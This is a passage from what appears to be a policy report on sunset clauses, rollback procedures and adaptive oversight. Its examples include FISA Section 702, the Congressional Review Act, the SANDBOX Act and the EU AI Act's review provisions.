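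Speed shortens the decision lag, because an agency that can suspend a rule by order doesn't have to wait for a new round of comments. The agency may also find it easier to admit a mistake, because its officials have not spent three years defending the rule and companies have not yet reorganised around it. But if the agency leaves a hasty rule in place, companies will eventually reorganise around that too.

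The evidence that faster adoption goes with faster correction is therefore very thin. It consists of a disputed link between deadlines and later safety problems, two cancer programmes of very different ages, and one liver drug. Researchers could get much better evidence from existing records. For every drug whose confirmatory trial failed, they could measure how long each regulator took to restrict or withdraw it after the results became public. They would also have to include regulators that had not yet acted. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* already tracks 241 drugs through five regulators in a similar way, but only up to approval.

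## Do sunset clauses expose bad rules?

Sunset clauses make lawmakers look at a rule again, but they rarely reveal whether the rule is bad. A sunset clause makes a rule or a public body expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This limits the decision lag by forcing a decision by that date. It doesn't by itself shorten the detection lag, because a deadline produces no evidence about how well the rule works. Lawmakers have often renewed expiring laws, or let them lapse, for reasons that had little to do with how well the laws worked.

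### What changes when a rule expires by default

Lawmakers can repeal a permanent law at any time, but they seldom do. Opponents have to get repeal onto a crowded agenda and then win as many votes as a new law would need. Under a sunset clause, the law expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so its supporters have to do that work instead. The clause can cover a whole law, a single power or an agency. A review clause is weaker, because it requires an evaluation by a set date but leaves the rule in force.

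| Provision | What happens if lawmakers do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A whole law expires | The law ends | US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |
| One power expires | The rest of the law continues without it | Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act |
| An agency expires | The agency closes | State agencies in Texas |
| Review clause | The rule stays, whatever the evaluation finds | The EU's AI Act |

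A sunset clause can remove more bad rules than repeal votes do, but it can also remove more good ones. Suppose any bill needs three approvals, and each approver backs a good bill 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. A good bill then passes 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a bad one about 3%. If rules are permanent and every rule comes up for a repeal vote, lawmakers remove 73% of the bad rules and 3% of the good ones, since repealing a bad rule is a good bill and repealing a good rule is a bad one. If the same rules expire unless lawmakers renew them, 97% of the bad rules disappear, but so do 27% of the good ones.

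The sunset clause removes an extra 24 of every hundred bad rules and an extra 24 of every hundred good ones. If a good rule does as much good as a bad one does harm, the clause is worthwhile only when more than half of the rules are bad, which is probably uncommon. But most permanent rules never come up for a repeal vote. If only one in five does, lawmakers remove about 15 of every hundred permanent bad rules, and the sunset clause is worthwhile once about a quarter of the rules are bad. So the value of a sunset clause depends heavily on how often lawmakers would otherwise ignore a rule.

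### Do lawmakers learn from temporary laws?

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen thinks sunset clauses can expose bad rules. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) notes that a significant share of the laws before Congress end automatically unless it acts, yet scholars had paid little attention to how such laws work. He thinks they suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can respond at once and decide again when they know more. This is similar to the economists' argument about option value, except that lawmakers act first and keep the option of stopping.

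One objection to sunset clauses is that people cannot plan around a law that may expire. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás accepts that temporary laws create uncertainty but thinks some of it is worth having. She argues that a law that never changes will eventually stop fitting the society it governs, so a little uncertainty now may make the law more dependable in the long run.

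Ranchordás is less confident that governments run their experiments well. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021), she argues that poor design often makes the results of experimental rules hard to interpret. A sandbox, for example, lets a few companies try a product under relaxed rules. If the companies volunteered, they may be more careful than their rivals, so good results may be weak evidence of what would happen if every company got the same freedom. An ordinary sunset clause is an even worse experiment because the rule usually applies to everyone, which leaves no comparison group like the one in the SEC's short-selling pilot.

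Rebecca Kysar (2011), a tax law scholar, argues that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers neither better information nor more flexibility, and she would rather they passed permanent laws. Her argument is easiest to see in tax. A company whose tax break expires every two years has to keep lobbying for it, and politicians who want the company's support have little reason to make the break permanent or to abolish it. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, reply that her argument is convincing for tax but that she applies it too widely.

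Very little data exists on whether sunset clauses expose bad rules. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, who has studied temporary laws, notes in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog that empirical research on how legislatures use them is scarce.

### Romano and Coffee on laws passed in a crisis

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School makes the best-known case for expiry dates in financial regulation. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she describes an Iron Law in which Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and so adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. She argues that flaws are inevitable because markets keep changing, and that American checks and balances make those flaws hard to remove, so regulation only gets tighter.

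Romano wants every financial law passed in response to a crisis, and the regulations that carry it out, to expire on a set date after an automatic review. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), she sees this as a remedy for Congress's habit of leaving rules alone after their flaws emerge. Congress has done something similar outside finance. Blackman's *Regulating After Crises* (2011) contrasts the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the Enron accounting scandal, with the Patriot Act, which followed the attacks of September 2001 and included some provisions with expiry dates.

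John Coffee of Columbia Law School thinks expiry dates would make financial rules worse. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018), he traces a cycle back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. A crash makes the public angry enough to demand strict rules. The public then loses interest, while the financial industry keeps working to weaken the rules, often until little is left. An expiry date would give the industry a second chance to fight the whole law, when hardly anyone else was paying attention.

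Romano and Coffee disagree mainly about whether a financial law with no expiry date will last. Romano expects it to stay in force, while Coffee expects it to be weakened over time. The record after 2008 gives Coffee some support. Congress eased oversight of mid-sized banks in 2018, and he observes that the United States retreated from reform much faster than after earlier crises. But Congress left much of the post-crisis law in place, as Romano would predict.

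The Senate's rules make Coffee's worry more serious. Most Senate bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, so 41 can block one. An industry that wants to weaken a permanent law has to find 60 votes, but if the law is expiring, it needs only 41 to block renewal, and it can offer those votes in return for changes it could not have won separately.

Romano's evidence supports mandatory review more strongly than automatic expiry. Congress could require an independent review after five years and commit to voting on the reviewers' proposals, while leaving the law in force if the vote failed. This would address much of the inertia without letting a minority of senators extract concessions by threatening to let the law expire. It would still depend on later Congresses keeping that commitment.

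### What happened to agencies in Texas

American states have tried sunset clauses on the largest scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and more than half the states soon had one, according to an early report by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. These laws put agencies on a timetable. In Texas, the commission evaluates each agency before its scheduled end date, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

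Texas closes few of the agencies it reviews. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977. After 42 of these reviews, about 7%, Texas abolished the agency or programme outright. After another 54, it abolished the agency or programme but moved its work elsewhere or merged it. In the 2007 session, the legislature continued 14 agencies, abolished one, and abolished another but transferred its functions, according to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007).

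The reviews may have succeeded even though they abolished only a small share of agencies, since most agencies probably do something useful and a review may improve an agency without closing it. The commission credits its work with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, and with a return of $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. But these are its own figures, and it has a reason to estimate generously because they help justify keeping it open. Savings are also a poor guide to whether the state removed rules that did more harm than good.

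The reviews may also have added rules. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use the process to enlarge government. The legislature has to pass a bill to keep an agency alive, so lobbyists attach other measures to it. The foundation would repeal the "must pass" provision. Both Coffee and the foundation expect a deadline to give well-organised groups more power, though Coffee worries that industries will weaken rules and the foundation worries that interest groups will expand them.

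Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, find that state laws putting expiry dates on agencies are associated with more consistent economic gains than laws putting them on individual rules, though the gains vary widely between states. Expiry dates on rules helped only where legislators exercised real oversight and a rule lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise, the dates became "symbolic deadlines". States that choose strict sunset laws may differ from others in many ways, so the clauses may not have caused all of these gains.

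Several states eventually gave up or suspended their reviews, which took a lot of time and seldom closed anything. The federal Department of Health and Human Services nearly took on a much bigger review. In January 2021 it finalised a regulation that would have attached expiry dates to most of its rules, requiring it to assess thousands of them or lose them. Broughel, in *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas*, recommended the regulation to state legislators as an example. The department withdrew it in 2022, under a new administration, before it took effect.

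Agencies do sometimes close on schedule. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold off the assets of failed savings banks, had an end date of 1995, according to McKinley in *Sunrises Without Sunsets*, and it closed that year. But its job was nearly finished, so closing it was easy.

### Surveillance powers that Congress always renewed

For most of its history, Section 702 was a standard example of routine renewal. The power dates from 2008 and lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. The messages of Americans who talk to those targets end up in the same databases. Congress gave the power an expiry date and set a new one at each renewal.

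Congress has generally amended Section 702 when renewing it, and debate intensifies as each expiry date approaches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). By 2024 lawmakers had evidence of misuse. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for civil liberties, notes that in March 2022 the government reported more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. The 2024 renewal tightened the FBI's procedures for searching Americans' messages and increased oversight of the bureau.

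The same renewal also widened the government's powers. Congress let agencies use Section 702 to collect information about drug trafficking and extended the law to more kinds of company. An expiry date gives everyone with a stake in a law a chance to change it, including those who want to expand it.

The FBI ran 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The law's renewal probably explains only part of the drop, because Congress mostly wrote into law approval steps the FBI had already adopted. The FBI may have adopted them partly because it knew the law was due to expire.

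Renewal became harder each time. CERL, an ethics and law centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the Senate passed the 2024 renewal shortly after the midnight deadline and for only two years, the shortest extension yet. In June 2026, seven Republican senators joined the Democrats to block another extension from advancing, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House then failed to pass a short extension before its recess. Section 702 expired on 12 June.

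The surveillance continued. Under the 2008 law, any order in force when the power expires remains valid until the order itself runs out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. A court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, so the Brennan Center calculates that the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, and it had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025.

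As of early December 2026, Congress had not restored the Section 702 surveillance power. Intelligence officials want it back, but 27 civil liberties groups oppose adding it to the annual defence bill without a warrant requirement, according to *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* (Starks, 2026). Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who supports renewal, has told the administration to settle the matter before his party takes over Congress, because he says a later version would be very different. The expiry date forced a real argument about warrants, but the result will depend heavily on which party controls Congress when it votes.

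### A cybersecurity law that lapsed by accident

Nobody seems to have wanted the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to end when it did. The 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking with the government and each other. It was set to expire after ten years, and it did so on 30 September 2025, as the government shut down because Congress had not agreed on a budget. Congress revived it in November as part of the deal to reopen the government.

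Since then, Congress has extended the law only for short periods. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports a second lapse. The latest extension, part of a temporary funding bill, expires on 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Business groups want a ten-year extension and hope to get it included in the defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

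The obstacle is largely one senator, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law. He says a long renewal must include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the law had no expiry date, Paul would have had to win support for his provision separately.

Each short extension also leaves too little time to learn anything. A lapse could have shown how much the law matters if officials had compared the number of warnings companies shared in the weeks before and after it. Instead, the debate has relied mainly on industry groups and officials saying that companies might share less.

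### An EU exception that keeps coming back

In 2021, the European Union passed a temporary rule that allowed but did not require companies to scan private messages for child abuse material, which its privacy law would otherwise have forbidden. The rule was meant to last three years while governments and the European Parliament agreed on a permanent law. They didn't agree, so they extended the temporary rule to April 2026.

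They still had no permanent law by then, and this time they could not agree on an extension either, so the rule lapsed. Parliament had wanted courts to play a part in any scanning, but it later dropped that condition and asked only to exclude encrypted messages, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. The EU reinstated the rule in July 2026, and it now runs until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

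The repeated deadlines have not shown whether the scanning does more good than harm. In 2023 the European Commission concluded that the data from companies and governments were too incomplete to say definitively whether it was proportionate. So when Parliament and the governments extended the rule the following year, they did not know how many children it had helped to protect or how many innocent people had come under suspicion. Being temporary may even have made the rule easier to keep, since each extension could seem like a short delay rather than a decision.

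### What a sunset clause needs

Lawmakers need to start collecting data as soon as the rule begins. They should decide in advance what would count as failure, because later supporters will find reasons to keep the rule and opponents will find reasons to end it. For a rule requiring audits of AI hiring tools, they might record how many audits find bias, how many tools employers then change and what the audits cost. The EU waited until companies were already scanning messages, then found that the companies' reports did not match.

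Someone other than the agency in charge of a rule should evaluate it, because an agency that has spent years defending a rule is unlikely to recommend ending it. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) identifies reviews as central to whether sunset clauses on emergency laws work. Texas assigns its sunset reviews to a separate commission with its own staff. A national audit office could review AI rules in the same way if it had people who understood the technology.

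A sunset clause's term should match the time it takes to learn whether the rule works. That took only a few days for China's circuit breaker, but it might take more than ten years and a recession for a rule on bank capital. If the term is too short, lawmakers vote before the results arrive and either renew the rule out of caution or drop it for no good reason. If the term is too long, a bad rule can keep doing harm for years after everyone knows it is bad.

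Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if renewal fails. The transition clause in Section 702 kept the surveillance going for nine months, so a missed deadline did not cause a sudden gap. But it reduced the pressure to agree, and Congress had still not acted almost six months later. European conditional drug authorisations also stay valid while a renewal is pending. A six-month extension that lawmakers could use only once would allow for accidents without making the expiry date meaningless.

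### Expiry dates in AI laws

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. Among other things, it required licensed professionals to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. In 2025 the legislature extended the act to July 2027 and limited that duty to high-risk conversations, such as those in which a client gives health details and gets medical advice. The expiry date probably helped bring about the change, but one year was very little time to find out whether the original duty had helped or annoyed people.

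The best-known federal proposal was a ban on regulation with an expiry date. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Some senators proposed five years instead, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

That ban would have failed most of the conditions above. The bill required no evaluation before the ten years were up, a long time in a field where ChatGPT was then two and a half years old. It would also have kept Congress from getting much of the evidence it would need for its next decision. If no state could enforce an AI law until 2035, nobody could compare states that had such laws in force with states that did not. A better version would have let a few states enforce their AI laws and measured the results.

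The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would provide better evidence. Developers would have to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme, which would produce data from the start and end after seven years unless Congress extended it. But the department would both run the programme and advise Congress on what should replace it, so Congress would also need advice from someone with no stake in the decision.

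## What makes a rule quick to withdraw without making good rules fragile?

A rule is quick to withdraw without being fragile if officials can suspend it within weeks when good evidence goes against it, but must justify a permanent repeal as carefully as they justified the rule. They should also be able to restore it through the same process. Few procedures work like this. Some are fast but require no evidence, while others require evidence but take a year or more, and one American procedure makes a repealed rule very hard to restore.

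### Seven ways to undo a rule

Rollback means suspending, narrowing or withdrawing a rule to return the law to an earlier state. The table lists the main methods, roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Method | Who can use it | What they must show | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the rule or not enforcing it | The agency that enforces it | Often very little, though a formal suspension needs a legal basis | Days |
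| Delaying the start date | Whoever made the rule | Usually the same as for an amendment | Weeks to months |
| Waiving the rule for one firm | The agency, if the law allows waivers | That the firm meets the law's conditions | Months |
| Amending an annex by delegated act | The European Commission | That the change meets conditions in the parent law | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it |
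| Repeal by an agency | The agency that made the rule | Reasons that fit the evidence | A year or more |
| Repeal by a legislature | Congress, or the European Parliament and Council | Nothing, if there are enough votes | Months to years |
| Annulment by a court | Judges, once someone sues | That the rule is unlawful | Years |

A court can suspend a rule before it decides the case, as an American appeals court did with net neutrality in 2024.

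Non-enforcement works well as a stopgap because officials can quickly stop bringing cases. But it is a poor lasting correction, because the rule stays in force and later officials can start enforcing it again. Companies that relied on the lull also have little protection. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) reports that, in a 2025 case about flavoured e-cigarettes, the Supreme Court held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest".

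### What an American agency must show

An American agency must meet the same legal test to repeal a rule as to adopt one. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to a car safety rule that the government had imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and rescinded again over about 60 official notices.

The 1977 version required airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. The road safety agency estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new administration and with the car industry in difficulty, the agency delayed the rule by a year and then repealed it. Manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of those belts would be easy to detach permanently. The agency said it could no longer count on much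 benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion.

The Court found this explanation inadequate. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not considered doing so. The manufacturers had argued that judges should treat a repeal as leniently as a refusal to regulate. The Court disagreed, and said that the same legal test applies whether an agency adopts a rule or repeals one.

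Meanwhile the manufacturers had become less ready to comply. In October 1982 the agency reported that they could not practicably meet the rule before September 1985, three years after the delayed start date. Officials can repeal a good rule in a few months and then need years to get its benefits back.

The U.S. Supreme Court made repeals somewhat easier in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), a case about isolated swearing on live television. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons, but it does not have to prove the new policy is better than the old one. It may have to explain more if the change contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy. The Court repeated this test in the e-cigarette case. The test helps agencies correct themselves because officials can admit a mistake without refuting everything their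 predecessors wrote.

Most of the delay comes from the public comment process before the final decision. An agency can skip this process for "good cause" only if comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest, and courts read this exception narrowly. If a reporting website started leaking patients' names, an agency could lift the requirement to use it that same day. It could not plausibly claim the same urgency just because it now thought a duty was too expensive. Even in an emergency, the agency has to give reasons for the change itself.

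### A fast repeal that is hard to reverse

Congress can avoid most of this through the Congressional Review Act of 1996. For 60 legislative days after an agency submits a rule, Congress can cancel it by a joint resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, counts one use before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025.

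Congress does not have to give reasons for overturning a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and the act bars courts from reviewing what Congress or an agency does under it. Most courts have concluded that they can't hear any claim under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is the Effect of Enacting a Congressional Review Act Resolution*.

The act is poorly timed for correcting mistakes. The 60 days usually run out before anyone can learn how well a rule works in practice, so Congress votes based on forecasts of its effects. Congress has found a way to review older decisions, but not in response to new evidence. If an agency never submitted a decision to Congress, members can ask the Government Accountability Office whether it counts as a rule. If the office decides that it does, the 60 days begin. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution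 of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes how both chambers voted in April 2026 to cancel a ban on mining in part of a Minnesota forest, more than three years after the government had imposed it.

GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* explains that after Congress disapproves a rule, the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a later law specifically authorises it. This bar is sensible, because an agency could otherwise reissue a rejected rule the next day. But it makes a mistaken repeal much harder to correct than a mistaken rule, since a bare majority of senators can remove a rule, while a law to restore it would normally need 60 votes.

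After Congress cancels a rule, the agency can sometimes issue a different version. In 2017 Congress cancelled a Labor Department rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits. Two years later the department issued a version that gave states more flexibility, and Congress let it stand. The workplace safety agency has been more cautious since Congress cancelled its standard on repetitive strain and similar injuries in 2001. In 2025, lawyers writing on Mondaq were still discussing how the agency might lawfully issue a new one.

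Those lawyers were relying on a court ruling that no longer stands. In 2017 Congress disapproved a long Federal Communications Commission rule on broadband privacy, part of which required companies to tell customers about data breaches. The commission issued a separate rule on breaches in 2024, and the industry sued. In August 2025 a panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the new rule. The majority compared the two rules as wholes and found them very different. The dissenting judge would have compared only the parts on data breaches, arguing that otherwise an agency could get around Congress with minor technical changes.

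The full Sixth Circuit set that ruling aside on 31 July 2026, in *Ohio Telecom Ass’n et al. v. FCC et al* (2026), and heard the case again in October. If the court agrees with the industry, the consequences could reach far beyond telecoms, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule*, because large rules contain many provisions that nobody in Congress objected to. If Congress had disapproved the mammogram rule, with its thirty-nine sound requirements and one bad one, the agency could not, on the industry's reading, reissue any of the forty without a new law.

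Congress could keep the fast vote and reduce the damage by letting the same simple majority remove the bar later. It could also let itself strike one provision and keep the rest.

### What the European Commission can change alone

Under the EU treaties, the Commission can use delegated acts to change only "non-essential" elements of a law, and each law must define what the Commission may change and how long the power lasts. The AI Act granted these powers for five years from August 2024, and they extend automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke the powers at any time.

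When the Commission adopts a delegated act under the AI Act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act but not amend it. Blocking takes a majority of all members of the Parliament, including absent ones, or a large majority of governments in the Council. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

The Commission can use this power to add or remove entries on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose studies showed that software for detecting cheating in exams now rarely accused innocent students. The Commission could take it off the list if the software no longer posed significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

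But the Commission can't use a delegated act to redefine AI, lift one of the Act's bans or loosen the main duties on high-risk systems. It can therefore correct mistakes about which systems the duties cover, but not about what the duties require. If Raposo is right that the high-risk duties are excessive, only the Parliament and the Council can loosen them. Postponing those duties also took a full amendment of the Act.

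### What easy rollback costs

If companies think a rule may soon disappear, many will put off complying. Suppose meeting a new audit rule costs a company €1 million if it starts now and €1.1 million if it rushes at the end. With a 20% chance of repeal before the deadline, waiting costs €880,000 on average, so the company waits. It will wait whenever it puts the chance of repeal above about 9%.

If most companies reason this way, few are ready when the deadline arrives, and their unreadiness becomes an argument for postponing the rule. The regulator also learns nothing about whether the rule works.

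When a rule is repealed, a company that has already spent its €1 million on compliance gets nothing back, while a rival that did nothing has saved the money. The first company will probably wait next time. A regulator can reduce the loss by accepting work done under the old rule as compliance with its replacement, but only if there is one.

Easy rollback also encourages lobbying, since a company that loses one argument can try again. Congress eased the post-crisis bank rules in 2018 without any special procedure, and an easier process would have given banks more chances to seek such changes. Expiry dates lead to repeated lobbying too, but on a known schedule. Limiting how often anyone can request the same rollback, for example to once a year unless they have new evidence, would help.

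### Can people rely on rules that change?

The legal-certainty objection is that people must be able to find out what the law requires and plan accordingly. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a basic principle of law. If officials can change a rule whenever they like, a company may build a product that is legal in March and illegal in June, and officials can favour their friends by choosing when to change it.

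One answer is to keep the principles stable and make only the details easy to change. A law could permanently give people the right to challenge an automated loan refusal, and let an agency adjust the form of the notice. This works as long as the principles still fit the technology. ChatGPT exposed a flaw in the basic structure of the draft AI Act that no change to an annex could have fixed.

Notice periods also help, although they matter more when a rule gets stricter. American law generally requires 30 days between publishing a rule and applying it, but exempts rules that relieve a restriction, because people don't need time to prepare to do less. People whom the rule protected may still need warning. For example, a hospital that relies on suppliers' safety reports would need time to arrange its own checks if those reports were no longer required.

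When a government publishes its reasons, companies can predict the next change and courts can catch favouritism. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models had no published reasons. A stable rule can also leave people uncertain if it is badly out of date, because they have to guess whether anyone will enforce it.

The last answer is to require equal proof for tightening and loosening a rule, as the Supreme Court did in the car safety case. If one direction needs less evidence, the rules will drift that way whatever the facts. The AI Act makes loosening harder than tightening, because it forbids the Commission to remove a use from the high-risk list if that would reduce overall protection. Equal proof seems right for most paperwork and audit rules. But where a mistaken change could do irreversible damage, for example by allowing the publication of dangerous model weights, the riskier direction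 should need stronger evidence.

### Waivers and the SANDBOX Act

A waiver lifts a rule for one company and leaves it in force for everyone else, so a mistake does less harm and the regulator may learn something. The *SANDBOX Act*, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would offer waivers to companies that use AI. Congress has not passed it.

A company would apply for a waiver to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would forward the application to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension, and if it didn't respond, the office could assume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for a maximum of ten years.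 Companies would have to report harm to consumers within 72 hours, and the programme would end after 12 years.

Cruz argues that developers could experiment while remaining accountable. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah, which opened a sandbox for all industries in 2021, and more than fifty countries with sandboxes for financial technology. In the committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, the chip designer Arm says a transparent waiver process would reduce uncertainty. An article in Lawfare adds that Congress could use the bill to make precise changes to old regulations, which the Congressional Review Act does not allow. It also notes that a waiver could not set aside a federal statute, a state law or a consumer's right to sue.

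The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The bill's text gives this claim some support. Companies could seek waivers from almost any federal regulation, not only those about AI, for any business or production method that uses AI even in part. For example, a meat packer that schedules its shifts with AI might apply to skip a hygiene rule. The director could also propose a waiver personally, overrule an agency that rejected it and then open it to other companies.

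The bill also makes it hard to correct a mistaken waiver. The director could revoke a waiver if the company broke its written agreement and failed to fix the breach within 30 days. But the bill doesn't clearly let the director revoke a waiver when the product is hurting people, unless the agreement covers that harm. Evidence of harm might therefore not be enough to end a waiver, even one that was granted partly because an agency stayed silent.

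Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress would consider them under a fast procedure. The idea is that companies will have shown they can operate safely without those rules. But much of the evidence would be self-reported by companies that had volunteered, and the list could include rules the director wanted repealed "for any reason".

A better version would let the agency suspend a waiver as soon as it had credible evidence of serious harm. The agency would choose participants at random from the qualified applicants, so that researchers could compare them with those not chosen, as in the SEC's short-selling pilot. Only rules that had gone through such a test could be repealed quickly.

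### A rollback clause for an AI reporting duty

Suppose a country requires companies that sell AI systems to hospitals to report every malfunction to the health agency within 72 hours, from a missed tumour to a misprinted appointment letter. Lawmakers suspect that the duty may be too broad, so they add this clause:

| Part of the clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | For two quarters in a row, fewer than 2% of reports on minor malfunctions lead to a warning, a repair or an investigation |
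| Who decides | The national audit office checks the figures, and the head of the health agency decides |
| Deadline | The audit office has 30 days and the agency another 60. If the agency misses its deadline, the suspension starts automatically |
| What applies meanwhile | Companies still report deaths, injuries and wrong diagnoses within 72 hours, and send a quarterly count of everything else |
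| How the duty returns | The full duty returns after 12 months unless the agency has changed or repealed it by the normal procedure. The agency can restore it sooner, with 30 days' notice, if the quarterly count doubles or a supposedly minor fault injures someone |

If the second bad quarter ended on 30 June, the agency would have to decide by 28 September. Companies would get relief within three months, and the agency would have a year for the slower process of permanent repeal. It would have to publish its reasons for suspending or keeping the duty. It could still issue a similar rule later.

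Automatic suspension is acceptable here because the serious reports continue. Automatically suspending reports of deaths would be reckless, because one in a thousand might reveal a fault about to kill more patients. Companies would also gain little by delaying compliance, since they would still have to file any report due before the suspension and keep their reporting systems running for the serious cases.

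They could flood the agency with trivial reports to push the useful share below 2%. The audit office would therefore check a random sample and leave out reports that the duty did not require. An American agency could write the whole clause into the original rule and take comments on it then, so it should not need a new round of comments each time the trigger was met.

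## How can AI oversight be built to notice and fix its own mistakes?

To notice and fix its own mistakes, an AI regulator needs a duty to measure the effects of its rules and a duty to respond when those effects are bad. Current AI laws contain few duties of either kind. They require companies to report dangerous events involving their models, but they require almost no one to report harm caused by a rule. Many reviews of the laws are also years apart.

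### How adaptable are the EU's digital laws?

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) summarises his study of eight digital laws that the European Union adopted between 2022 and 2024. They include the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Chips Act (which supports semiconductor manufacturing). He checked the text of each law against fourteen criteria in four groups.

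| Group | What Schrepel checked | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Whether officials must collect data on the law's effects, whether the data arrive in real time, and whether software can read them | About three-quarters of the laws require some data. Only the Digital Services Act comes near real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms |
| Triggers | Whether the law sets indicators and a timetable for review, and whether the review is compulsory | Only the Chips Act and the AI Act define indicators. Reviews usually come every three to five years |
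| Means of change | Which parts officials can change, by what procedure, and whether they can make the rules both stricter and looser | Officials can often update technical details, but core definitions take new legislation |
| Learning | Whether some body has the job of proposing changes, who can start a revision, and whether officials must consult people and assess the effects | In all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision |

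Schrepel concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes". The Commission receives information but is almost never required to act on it. Six of the laws use phrases such as "where appropriate", which let the Commission decide whether to act. A stricter law might require the Commission to open a review once one in five small companies has stopped selling a product because of compliance costs. Officials could still keep the rule, but they could not delay reviewing it.

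The study covers the wording of the laws, and nobody yet knows whether laws that meet more of the criteria correct mistakes sooner. Most of the eight laws are too new to have much of a record. A law can also change quickly outside its review timetable, as the AI Act did when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

The Commission's monopoly comes mostly from the EU treaties, which let it alone propose most laws, so the drafters of a single digital law could not have removed it. But they could have given others the right to demand a review. Schrepel wants national authorities, technical bodies and campaign groups to have that right once the evidence passes a threshold that lawmakers set in advance.

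### What the AI Act allows

The EU AI Act does better than most of the eight laws, at least on paper. *Article 112* requires the Commission to check once a year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses and the list of bans. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on broader matters, such as whether to add new areas to the high-risk list. These reports must cover the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed and the number of companies that have entered the market.

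The count of new companies is one of the few figures in the Act that could reveal over-restriction, but it leaves out companies that never started and is not due until four years after the Act came into force.

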